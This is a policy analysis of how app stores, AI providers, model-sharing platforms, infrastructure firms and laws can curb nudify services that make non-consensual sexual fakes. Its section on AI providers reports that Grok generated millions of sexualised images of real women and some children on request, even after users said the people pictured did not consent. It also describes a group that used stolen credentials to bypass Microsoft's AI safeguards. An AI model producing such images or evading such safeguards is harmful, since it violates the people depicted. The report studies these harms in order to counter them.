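Tsai argues that App Review cannot defend against developers who change an app after approval, and can only punish them afterwards. This was true of the network in November, because the reviewers saw a working pet-portrait tool and the sexual interface came from a website the developer controlled.

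Disguise is a poor excuse for approving the other apps. Many of the apps in the April test produced a nude image of a woman from her photo in response to a short typed request, on their free version, which surprised some of their developers. These developers had not changed anything after approval, so a reviewer with one AI-generated photo could have caught the apps in a minute. In the counts known so far, such apps are also more common than disguised ones, with 135 found in October and 48 from the disguised network a month earlier. The researchers who used the boy's accounts would have missed most of the disguised apps, so the two groups probably overlap little.

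Repeating the October test would take one person less than two working weeks. Checking 15 results for each of 14 search terms means reviewing 210 apps per store, or 420 across both, which would take 70 hours at ten minutes per app. Apple and Google could do this every month, using their own search records to find the terms customers have moved on to.

Disguised apps need other methods, and the researchers who found the network used several that a store could copy:

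- arriving at the app the way customers do, through its adverts, and from an ordinary account instead of a reviewer's
- searching Meta's public advert library for sexual adverts that lead to a store page
- following the websites an app relies on, since a domain that serves one disguised app may serve dozens

Searching for apps linked to known services seems especially productive. Apple found 19 apps from a list of domains, and AI Forensics started with one app and found 444 records without access to the stores' internal data. Apple knows who owns each developer account, where its payments go and which other apps it has published, so it should be able to do better than outsiders.

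A store could also delay paying new developers. Apple and Google already pay developers weeks after a sale. If a store held a new developer's first 90 days of revenue and refunded customers when it found hidden sexual features, an app that lasted five or six weeks would earn its owner nothing, and the owner would lose the money spent on adverts. Banks impose similar delays on risky merchants. Honest new developers would also have to wait for their income, which would hurt small businesses, and the delay would not affect apps that take payment outside the store's system.

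When app stores remove an app, they should also act on copies already installed. Apple and Google may hesitate to delete software from people's phones, and for most rule-breaking apps they would be right to hesitate. But they could at least stop taking payments for a removed nudify app and warn its users, along with the parents of young users such as 13-year-olds.

More aggressive enforcement will also hurt innocent developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran App Review and wrote its guidelines, says he deliberately kept them vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of app and bad actors could not argue around the rules. Tsai quotes his account of a case in which Apple combined vague rules with a severe penalty. Apple closed the account of a developer who made an AI photo app, so the developer lost all their apps, and it did not identify an app, date or screenshot in its notice. Shoemaker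 also says that App Review has been closing accounts itself since about the middle of 2026, with no apparent oversight. A separate fraud team used to handle these closures.

Shoemaker's evidence is one outsider's reading of a few notices, but the problem is easy to fix. A test with an AI-generated photo produces a picture, a date and the version of the app that made it, all of which that notice lacked. Apple could send these to the developer, who could then fix the app or show that the test was wrong.

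## Can AI model and API providers cut off the supply?

An app store has to test an app to find out what it does. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers already receives the photo, the request and the finished picture, so it can block a fake nude before anyone sees it. But it can block only images made on its own computers, and many nudify sites seem to run models themselves.

### Where the AI comes from

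People who make abusive images or scam messages can get the AI they use in four ways, and the model's developer has much more control over some than others.

| Source of the AI | What the provider sees | What the provider can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own chatbot or app | Each user's account, photos, requests and results | One request, one account or the whole feature |
| A hosted API | A business customer's requests and results, but usually not who that customer's users are | One request, or the customer's access |
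| Stolen or resold API access | Requests that seem to come from an honest customer | The stolen key, once somebody notices |
| An open-weight model on the seller's own or rented machines | Nothing after the download | Nothing |

Providers have nearly as much control over a hosted API as over a chatbot. Closing one API customer's access can stop a service with thousands of users, which banning a single chatbot user cannot do. But it is hard for providers to know who their customers really are, because a nudify site can sign up as a photo editor. If a service runs on a stolen key, disabling that key also interrupts the work of the company that owns it.

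The nudify sites that sell API access to resellers are providers too, but refusing requests would defeat the purpose of their business.

### When one company owned the whole loop

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and also owns X. It therefore controlled the model, the posts in which users asked for images, the audience that saw the results and the subscriptions. It could change any of these without waiting for a bank, a host or an app store.

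*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how Grok made it quicker to create and circulate sexual fakes on X. An abuser normally has to find a tool, get a photo, make the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photo with a request, and Grok posted the altered picture in the same conversation. This also advertised the feature, since readers saw what Grok would do and how to ask for it.

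Use of Grok's image generator rose sharply after 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. On 6 January, X's head of product wrote that the site had just recorded the highest engagement in its history, though he did not mention the images.

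The Times, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics independently estimated how many of the images were sexual. AI Forensics' findings appear in Bouchaud's report, *Grok Unleashed*.

| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
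| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, underwear or swimwear, among other signs | 65% |

The Times used its share to estimate that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualised. The Center used its own share to estimate about three million out of 4.6 million images over 11 days, according to The Independent. Most of the gap arises because the Center also counted men and children. None of the definitions refers to consent, so the counts include some pictures of people who wanted them, like Musk's. Even the lowest estimate is about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

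*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center estimated that number by scaling up from the 101 sexualised images of children it found in its sample. With so few in the sample, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

### Did the payment gate deter abuse or sell it?

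On 9 January 2026, X began letting only paying users generate images through Grok's public replies. (The Times gives 8 January, probably because of the time difference.) On 14 January, X added technical safeguards and said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing.

The payment gate reduced the number of people who could request images, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images dropped significantly. But for the five days until the new safeguards, subscribers could still get Grok to undress strangers in images, and Futurism noted that Grok's website still did this for free. Ding and colleagues point out that a single model can have several interfaces, so closing one leaves the others open.

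X also differs from nudify sites that sell credits because it charges a flat monthly fee, which many users were already paying for other reasons. Restricting the feature to subscribers cost those users nothing extra, and it gave other people who wanted to make fake nudes a reason to subscribe. Lefkowitz argues, in an audit of 43 incidents that Fontana and colleagues cite, that the paid tier made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

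However, a subscription links a request to a payment card, which may deter some people. X could settle the question by publishing how many people subscribed that week and what they asked Grok to do.

ISD has the best outside record of demand. It found more than 428,000 posts from between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were from between the end of December and 11 January, but there were still over 33,000 in February and over 15,000 in March.

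ISD's request counts are useful mainly for their trend. The Times estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, more than four times as many as all the requests ISD found in five months. ISD's search must therefore have missed most of them. People can also make requests that Grok doesn't answer, so a fall in requests does not measure a fall in images.

The busiest period ended three days before the 14 January safeguards, so they cannot have started the decline. The timing fits the payment gate better, but it also fits the public outcry and the end of a craze. Daily requests fell by more than half between February and March, weeks after both changes, which suggests many people were losing interest or giving up.

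The safeguards did more to change what the pictures showed. Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still changed women's clothes in some other ways. The restrictions also did not apply to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still making some abusive images, although ISD concluded that it "appears to have stopped" making them on request. The researchers collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, and were able to analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as abusive, but after adding human checks, they estimated that about 1,500, or 3%, were abusive.

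That is far below the 41% to 65% of early January, but the researchers used a narrower definition, which requires a real person and a request for sexualised imagery. Abusive images appeared throughout the five weeks, and nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. If the limit on free users was still in force, subscribers requested all of these images, and having to pay did not deter them.

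### What X knew and left in place

Refusing new requests does not remove images that are already online. ISD found in late March that sexualised images from December were still on X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported the same problem. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. The platform removed nothing for three weeks, but acted quickly when they reported the same kind of material as a breach of copyright.

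Vergnolle blames a lack of effort. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

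Some of the failures are hard to excuse as mistakes about consent. A nudify site receives only a photo, but Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images of people even when the user had told it that those people did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Regulators have acted more slowly than the images spread. The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December 2026. Ofcom opened an investigation in January and in October moved to the phase of deciding whether X broke the law. X acted within two weeks of the surge, so public pressure worked faster than either investigation. Commercial pressure may also have helped, since NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store.

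### What bans and lawsuits have stopped

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell access to models that other people build on, and they usually respond to abuse by closing accounts. OpenAI banned the accounts in the cases it described in 2025, and also disabled the API key behind the spam tool AkiraBot. AkiraBot needed the model for every message, so its tailored pitches would have stopped immediately. Its operator could then open another account, download a language model or go back to fixed messages.

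A ban achieves less when the seller has used the model to build a finished product. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned someone who used its Claude models to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The ban made it harder to write new versions, but the copies already sold did not need Claude to work. Similarly, the hacker who used a stolen key to build part of a stolen-card shop with Claude can keep the shop open after the key is switched off.

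Nudify services that depend on a hosted model are more like AkiraBot than the ransomware seller, because they have to call the model for every picture. If the provider refuses their requests, they can't sell pictures until they find another model. Cutting off access is therefore a good way to disrupt any service that relies on a hosted model.

Microsoft has gone further and sued a group that ran an AI misuse service on stolen access. In the lawsuit, made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused the group of using customers' stolen credentials to get into its hosted AI service, bypassing the safeguards and reselling access. A month later it named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said that people had used the access to make non-consensual sexual images of celebrities, among others.

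A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and the company revoked the group's access. Members of the group then began blaming one another online. This is good evidence that the lawsuit disrupted the sellers, but not that their customers stopped. The customers could have gone to another reseller, a nudify site or an open-weight model, and Microsoft could see them only while they used its service.

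Stolen access is also unreliable for the seller. The customer whose key was stolen gets the bill, and if each image costs one cent, 100,000 images add $1,000 to it, which somebody will probably notice. Until then, the seller pays nothing for computing, which would raise the profit in the worked example from $158 to $200 per 1,000 sign-ups. The seller would save much more with an expensive model, so the providers with the best models have the most reason to watch for stolen keys.

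The companies' reports are a poor guide to how many people return after a ban, because they count accounts and cases, and someone who returns under a new name looks like a new customer.

### Models that anyone can download

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) shows how much abuse takes place beyond the reach of any of these companies. The researchers collected 24,105 sexual fakes (15,902 images and 8,203 videos) from a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026, then used a commercial detection tool to estimate which model had made each one.

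Wan, an open-weight video model, accounted for 66.5% of the videos. The Stable Diffusion family made 42.7% of the images according to the paper's summary, or 42.4% according to its main text, and Flux, another downloadable model, made 15.3%. The image shares cover only pictures that AI made from scratch. Cui and colleagues excluded 2,363 photos in which AI had replaced only the clothes, because the tool often misclassifies those as real photographs.

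Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have saved, and releasing a safer model does not remove those copies. SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, was still one of the main tools on the board in 2026. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but others can train the downloaded model further on sexual material.

Many safeguards also assume a different kind of product from a nudify site. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) reviews the methods that NIST, the US standards institute, recommends against synthetic sexual images. Blocking certain words in requests, for example, helps when users describe what they want, but on a nudify site the user may only upload a photo, and the owner wants the abusive result.

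Volunteers can also replace a paid service. Cui and colleagues found a matching fake in the same thread for 22.6% of 16,876 requests, while Medeiros and colleagues counted only 62 replies to 17,702 requests in their 4chan data. Part of the difference must come from method, because Cui and colleagues used face recognition to look for any fake of the same person, including fakes not made in response to the request. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, a ban on commercial services would leave many people with a free but slower alternative.

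### What model-sharing platforms can do

Many people who buy from nudify sites still can't run a model themselves. They would need to install software, choose a model and own a suitable graphics card. In the examples that Cui and colleagues give, the card needs about 8 gigabytes of memory for images and 24 for video. A seller has to set this up only once, and often starts with a file from a model-sharing platform.

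The largest of these platforms are Hugging Face and Civitai. Users post modified versions of popular models there, including small add-ons that let a model reproduce a specific person's face. In 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Ding and colleagues cite a 404 Media report that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

Cui and colleagues found the same pattern a year later. Links shared on the 4chan board led to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, nearly all on a single archive site. Most had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original platform had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. Cui and colleagues conclude that platforms should focus on checking models before publishing them.

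A ban on models of real people would also miss most victims. Of the 1,451 sexual models, 864 reproduced a particular person, and 98.6% of those depicted female celebrities. Yet 55.8% of the fakes in the study showed people who were not famous. Making a fake of a classmate takes only one photo and a general model. Platforms that want to hinder nudify sites should therefore prioritize the other 587 models, which produce sexual images of anybody or of a broad type of person.

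Even this would affect new sellers more than established ones, because a site that already has a working model keeps its copy and needs the platform only for improvements. The platforms matter most when the technology changes, as is happening now with video, because sellers then have to look for new models.

### Which models do commercial services run?

The 4chan study has no data on which models paid services use, because those services could not be observed. ISD's view is that they typically run on models such as Stable Diffusion. This is plausible because those models refuse nothing once a seller has modified them, but ISD did not test the models behind its 181 sites.

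ISD's survey of the sites' infrastructure leaves room for other arrangements. Twenty-eight sites used Vercel, which hosts the visible part of a website, so their image models must run somewhere else, either on rented graphics processors or behind another company's API. ISD could not tell which from the outside.

Closed models can produce some of this material too. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's finding that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis. A general photo editor that uses a hosted model might therefore make sexualised images even if neither its owner nor the model's developer intends it. AI providers are best placed to stop these cases, and face-swap and editing apps are common in the app stores.

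Researchers could find out more by uploading an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site and running the detection tool on the result. This might work well for video, but the tool is least reliable for undressed photos, the main product of most nudify sites, because most of the picture is unchanged. Providers could also check by searching their own API traffic for large numbers of requests to remove clothes.

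### Laws that reach the providers

Most laws on fake nudes punish the people who make or share them. Ding and colleagues read 63 US state laws and found that only five explicitly addressed technology companies, and two of those five concerned websites that display the images. Arkansas allows its attorney general to sue the developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such images, so it fits nudify sites better than general models. Minnesota went further in May 2026 and banned websites and apps from letting users nudify pictures, but its law does not cover the underlying models.

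The EU's ban on AI nudification took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not offer an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against making nudified images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Penalties go up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.

The new ban covers small services that the older duty to assess risks misses. That duty applies only to platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, and the busiest site in ISD's study had about nine million visitors a month worldwide. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing rules against X, and for X this is a strong objection. The ban is harder to apply to a model file, because anyone who downloads the file can remove its safeguards, and a fine would do little to deter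 an anonymous seller outside Europe.

### What if each image cost ten times as much?

Providers could also hurt nudify services by raising their computing costs. In the worked example, increasing the cost of an image from one cent to ten cents turned a profit of $158 per 1,000 sign-ups into a loss of $220.

The seller's profit disappears when each image costs a little under five cents. The 3,000 free images account for most of the cost, so the seller's obvious response is to stop giving them away. The 1,200 paid images would then cost $120 at ten cents each. That would leave the seller $80 of the $200 remaining after affiliate and payment costs, provided that 2% of sign-ups still pay.

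That assumption is generous, because sellers offer free images to persuade people to buy. Each customer now contributes only $4, so if half of them leave, the profit falls to $40. The seller would need almost 40 paying customers per 1,000 sign-ups, twice as many as before, to get back to $158. If the seller offered one free image instead of three, it would still lose $20.

Fixed costs make the position worse. If the service with 50,000 sign-ups a month drops the free quota and keeps all its customers, it makes $4,000 a month before fixed costs. With fixed costs of $5,000 a month, it loses $1,000. It could raise its prices, but buyers could switch to a cheaper site unless every other site with the same costs raised its prices too.

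Model providers have little power to raise the cost of an image to ten cents while open-weight models remain available. A rented processor that makes 240 images an hour would have to cost $24 an hour, rather than the $2 assumed earlier. Costs would rise that much only for sellers who had to use an expensive hosted model or whose computing suppliers kept cutting them off.

Video is the exception for now. Cui and colleagues estimate that a clip from a recent version of Wan costs about 17 times as much as an image through an API. If an image costs one cent, giving 1,000 sign-ups three free clips each would cost $510, more than the total sales in the example. A seller offering free video to attract customers therefore has to limit it strictly or find cheaper computing. But costs are already falling. 4chan users shared a guide, written for ordinary video-making, that described how to cut the time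 needed to make a clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to five.

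## Do services come back after a shutdown?

A court or police force can close a service, but the owner can open a new website and the customers can go to a competitor. Officials usually announce how many websites or domains (web addresses) they have taken down, but this is a poor measure of success because one owner may have several domains and may reopen within a day. A shutdown works if fewer people use such services in total and sellers as a group make fewer sales.

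Displacement can be partial. Suppose the closed services had a share s of all customers, and a fraction d of those customers move to a competitor or follow the old service to its new address. The whole market then shrinks by

s × (1 − d).

If police close services with half of all customers and 60% of those customers move, the market loses 20% of its customers (0.5 × 0.4). The 40% who don't move may not find the new address, may fear a scam or a police trap, or may never have been very interested.

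### San Francisco's suit against nudify sites

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, two years before he sent letters to Apple and Google. The sites had about 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports the first settlement, reached in mid-2025. Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again. By then, ten of the most-visited nudify sites were offline or unavailable in California. Some registrars and registries, the companies that sell and administer domains, had helped.

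Progress then slowed. By February 2026 the city had sued the operators of 22 sites (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). It had served papers on eight defendants, settled with two, and expected to win by default against at least three others, who had not defended the case. Eleven sites had closed, one more than in June 2025, though Chiu added "at least in California".

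A site that blocks only California may lose few of its visits. ISD traced 3.1 million of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites it studied, or about 2%, to the United Kingdom. If Californians visit at the same rate per person as British people, a site that blocks only California loses about 1% of its visits. The city has not published how many of the 11 sites went offline everywhere.

Traffic figures don't settle the question either. The 16 sites averaged about two million visits a month each before the suit, and the ten leading sites that Indicator tracked averaged about one million each in October 2025. Because the two lists contain different sites, these averages don't show that traffic halved. Traffic to Indicator's ten sites grew only 4% over the six months to October, so they did not absorb a large new audience in that period. But some closures came earlier, and customers could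 have gone to smaller sites, phone apps or Telegram.

The $100,000 penalty is small compared with the $3.5 million annual budget that a whistleblower described at one large operator, though Briver's own income is unknown. The permanent ban probably matters more, because it applies to any similar site the company or its owners might open.

Default judgments could also help close sites whose owners never come to court. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2024) that the city could use them to obtain orders affecting registrars, web hosts and payment processors.

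Victims have much more trouble suing for themselves. Chiu told Mantzarlis that it is almost impossible to determine which website made a particular image. A city can sue over the tool without tracing an image to it. Meta's suit against Joy Timeline, the other prominent case, concerns adverts on Meta's own platforms.

### Closing the places where people share fakes

An earlier ban drove much of the growth of MrDeepFakes, once the largest forum for sexual deepfakes. According to Ding and colleagues, Reddit closed a deepfake community with more than 90,000 subscribers in February 2018, and many members moved to MrDeepFakes. People then used the forum to learn to make deepfakes as well as to share them, and the developers of a popular face-swap program linked to it for technical help.

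MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Der Spiegel and the research group Bellingcat, according to *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026). Nobody has published a count of where the forum's users went. The 4chan posts that Medeiros and colleagues collected start in June 2025, a month after the closure, so they can't show whether that community grew when the forum closed. The 4% rise at leading nudify sites is also weak evidence that users moved there, because the forum's members mostly wanted videos of celebrities, and many wanted to learn how to make them.

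American authorities have since seized more sites of this kind. Federal agencies took two domains in June 2026, and Manhattan prosecutors took 12 in September that carried fakes of about 1,200 people. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2026), in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, said it would keep watching to stop the sites from reopening under other domains. The number of domains seized can be higher than the number of businesses closed, since the same office once seized 12 domains that belonged to only five sellers of stolen card details. All 14 domains seized in 2026 carried finished fakes rather than tools for making them. Neither the federal agencies nor the Manhattan office has published traffic figures from after the seizures.

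A marketplace can lose its whole trading community at once, but sellers and buyers often move together to another market. After police seized the drug market AlphaBay, many of its users went to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring it. Similarly, after Telegram closed Huione Guarantee in May 2025, many of its traders moved within weeks to another guarantee market on Telegram, in which Huione already held a stake. Sellers still lost some time and contacts, but a platform that removes one market and leaves its nearest rival open mostly shifts the fees to that rival.

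### What police achieved against attack services

Nobody can count the fake nudes that people make in private, so the effect of closing a nudify site is hard to measure. But booters, the paid services that knock people offline, leave evidence at the victim's end. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used five years of records from decoy computers that booters had tried to use in attacks, along with the running totals of attacks that booters publish on their websites. They compared the weekly number of attacks after each police action with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

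*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies a larger international campaign that began in December 2022. The police redirected the seized domains to a warning page and worked with the researchers, who could then see how many people still visited the old addresses.

| Action | What the authorities or platform did | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The forum HackForums closed its booter section and banned booter adverts | Significant fall worldwide | 13 weeks |
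| December 2017 to June 2018 | British police bought search adverts warning that attacks are illegal | Attacks on UK targets stopped growing while others rose | About six months |
| December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests | Down by a third | At least 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | Police seized 49 domains and arrested seven people | Down 20% to 40% | About six weeks |
| May 2023 | Police seized 13 more domains | Almost none | – |

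Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect. According to a research summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and sentences in one country did not influence attackers in another. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) measured traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and found evidence that the 2018 seizures had only a temporary effect. One service was soon operating from a new domain.

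The forum ban had a longer-lasting effect than any of the seizures. It removed the place where sellers advertised and customers compared them, though the services stayed online. A replacement forum opened a few months later, but it had fewer than 800 members when it closed in 2018. Sellers moved to separate chat channels, so new customers no longer had one obvious place to look. Pages that rank the "best" nudify tools serve a similar purpose to the forum, so search results are a promising place to intervene.

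More than half of the booters seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in May 2023 came back, typically within two days. But the new domains had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, although they looked much the same.

The December 2022 seizures closed about half of all working booters, including most of the largest. Attacks fell by 20% to 40%, then returned to their earlier level after about six weeks. If the closed services had carried out 50% to 70% of attacks (an assumed share), roughly 20% to 70% of their trade moved elsewhere or returned almost at once.

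Surprisingly, attacks recovered even though the reopened sites remained quiet. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that two major booters survived both rounds of seizures and stayed steady, and that no rival suddenly took over the market, so the recovery was probably spread over many services. The customers who kept using booters may also have been the heaviest users, so a smaller number of customers could have launched as many attacks as before. If nudify services followed a similar pattern, shutdowns would reduce the number of abusers but might not reduce the number of victims.

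The May 2023 seizures probably achieved so little because they targeted services that were already weak. Ten of the 13 domains belonged to booters that police had closed the previous December, according to TechSpot. Seizing a service's domain again within a few months can keep that service small, but it won't shrink the overall market if customers have already moved to other services.

The campaign did damage users' trust. British police also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues found forum and chat messages suggesting that users felt less safe, and some operators left the business.

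### Why reopening is easy, and what it costs

Sellers often prepare for a closure. ISD found Telegram bots whose descriptions explained what to do if Telegram removed them, sometimes with links to backup bots or to the connected website. People who write articles ranking such bots update their lists as bots disappear. Most of the 28 sites that ISD examined closely also had a Telegram channel, bot or affiliate group, so their owners could tell customers about a new address.

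A website is nearly as easy to replace, because the sites mostly use standard software that owners can quickly set up with another host. Owners also keep any model they have downloaded, or can rent one from a site that sells API access.

Registering companies abroad slows down anyone trying to identify or sue a site's owner. One of the busiest sites has companies registered in England, including at a house in Norwich, and in Belize, while its terms of service are governed by Estonian law. A British court can reach the English company, but the owner may keep the money and software in another company.

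A seller who moves to a new address still loses visitors. Search engines have to find and rank the new site, and links on other websites lead to the old one. Search and links brought in about 41% of visits to ISD's ten busiest sites. Another 52% came directly, and customers who type the old address or use a bookmark will see a police notice if the authorities control the domain. The notice on the seized booter domains received about 1.8 million ordinary visits in seven and a half months.

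In the worked example, a service with 50,000 sign-ups a month makes $7,900 before fixed costs of $5,000. If it reopens with 80% to 90% less traffic and sign-ups fall in proportion, it makes $790 to $1,580 before those costs and loses about $3,400 to $4,200 a month. It needs about 63% of its old traffic to break even. A large operator can cover these losses from savings or its other sites, but a small one may give up. A bot with almost no fixed costs can wait for its traffic to return.

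Search engines can prolong the loss by removing services from their results. British police sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters between April and August 2024, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have now almost disappeared from search. Removal would probably hurt nudify sites more than it hurt booters, because someone who wants one fake picture is less likely to know where else to look.

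Customers also have to trust the replacement. Anyone can copy the look of a closed nudify site and take payment without producing an image, and a new site may not honour unused credits from the old one. These doubts help the police, but they also help well-known sellers that are still open.

### A few suppliers and fewer owners

The 181 sites on ISD's list depend on a few companies. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, serves about 58% of them, and Vercel hosts 16%. Namecheap registered about 36% of the domains, while GoDaddy and Cloudflare's registrar each account for about 12%. Google's certificate service, which lets browsers open encrypted connections, covers 58% of the sites, and 51% use Google's tool for managing tracking code.

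The companies are weaker chokepoints than these shares suggest, because a seller can get a new certificate free from another provider and a new domain for a few dollars. Registrars were a weak chokepoint in the spam trade for the same reason. ISD concludes that several companies would have to act together and keep doing so.

Google sign-in may be harder to replace. Lakatos found it on 53 of 85 nudify sites. If Google withdrew it, a site would need another way to log in, and customers who had only used Google might lose access to credits they had paid for. New visitors would have to register with an email address, which takes longer and may feel less private. Withdrawing sign-in would not close a site, but it would interrupt sales to both existing and new customers. A registrar can do that only by taking away the domain.

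The companies also have good reasons to be cautious. Cloudflare has long argued that a company that protects websites from attack should not decide what they publish, although it has dropped a few sites, such as the forum 8chan in 2019. If it acts against one kind of content, governments and campaigners will ask it to act against others. Cloudflare does not host most of the sites it protects, so dropping a customer may leave the site online. When people log in to a site with a Google account, Google sees the login but not what they do afterwards. These companies serve so many websites that an automatic search for nudify tools would catch lawful sites by mistake.

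Most of these objections are weaker when an outsider sends a specific complaint with proof of what the tool does, and weaker still when a court has ruled. Cloudflare and Namecheap helped police suspend and redirect the seized booter domains, so they can act quickly when law enforcement asks. Their account records may be even more useful than their power to disconnect a site. The owners of 80% of the domains ISD studied hide their names in the public register, but they still had to open accounts with their suppliers. Vu and colleagues mention a booter operator who was arrested in 2018 after an investigation that began with his Cloudflare service, which was linked to his Google account. San Francisco traced its first ten sites partly through companies that supply search and payments, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

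Identifying owners matters because there are fewer owners than sites. By matching the small icons browsers show for each site, ISD found at least 12 groups of domains that seem to share an operator. It also found five groups with the same contact email address, and confirmed three shared owners from the sites' terms of service. These groups may overlap, so the counts can't be added together. In one group, the operator ran two similar sites and three promotional accounts on X, each for a different gender or sexual orientation.

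Ten domains share one internet address at Vercel, but this is weaker evidence because large hosts commonly put unrelated customers on the same address. The icons and email addresses are better evidence, though a reseller might copy an icon along with the rest of a site.

Closing one domain at a time does little to stop an owner with several sites, who can send customers to the others. An injunction like Briver's covers all of an owner's sites, and so would a supplier closing every account the owner holds. These measures achieve less against a seller who rents the model from someone else, because whoever rents it out can find another reseller.

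### Laws on supplying the tools

Laws that punish only the people who make or share fake nudes pose little risk to people who sell the tools. Newer laws also apply to those who supply them.

The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes supplying nudification tools a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove non-consensual intimate imagery after someone flags it. British authorities now have a clear basis for asking a registrar, host or payment company to stop serving a nudify site, including one registered at a house in Norwich. ISD says it is too early to judge the Act's effect and asks regulators to clarify what hosting companies must do under older rules. Authorities will be able to enforce the Act much more easily against owners with companies, property or customers' money in Britain than against anonymous owners elsewhere.

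The US Take It Down Act of 2025 applies at a later stage, when images are published. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. A nudify site can avoid both rules by giving each picture only to the customer who ordered it. The first person convicted under the Act was an abuser, not a seller of tools. He received 15 years in prison in September 2026, after investigators found more than 3,000 real and AI-made abuse images on his devices, as Cole reports.

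Minnesota's ban on letting users nudify pictures carries fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI, supported by the US Justice Department, sued to block it on free speech grounds. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in September to suspend the law during the case, finding that the need to protect victims outweighed any harm to xAI. He has not yet ruled on the free speech question.

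The law may still fail on that question. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *nudification* posts that it is too broad because it counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even when the person pictured has consented. Covering consenting adults makes the law easier to enforce, since prosecutors don't have to find the person pictured and prove a lack of consent, but it also makes the law easier to challenge. If a court struck it down, Minnesota would lose its rule against even the sites that nobody would defend. A narrower law could cover only tools that sellers advertise for undressing people or that lack any working safeguard against it.

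xAI is also an unusual defendant, because it is a large American company that can afford lawyers and has to obey the court. An anonymous operator could ignore a Minnesota fine, just as several of San Francisco's defendants failed to answer its suit. Against such an operator, the law is useful mainly if a court orders American registrars, hosts and payment companies to stop serving the site. The same is likely to be true of the EU's ban on nudification tools.
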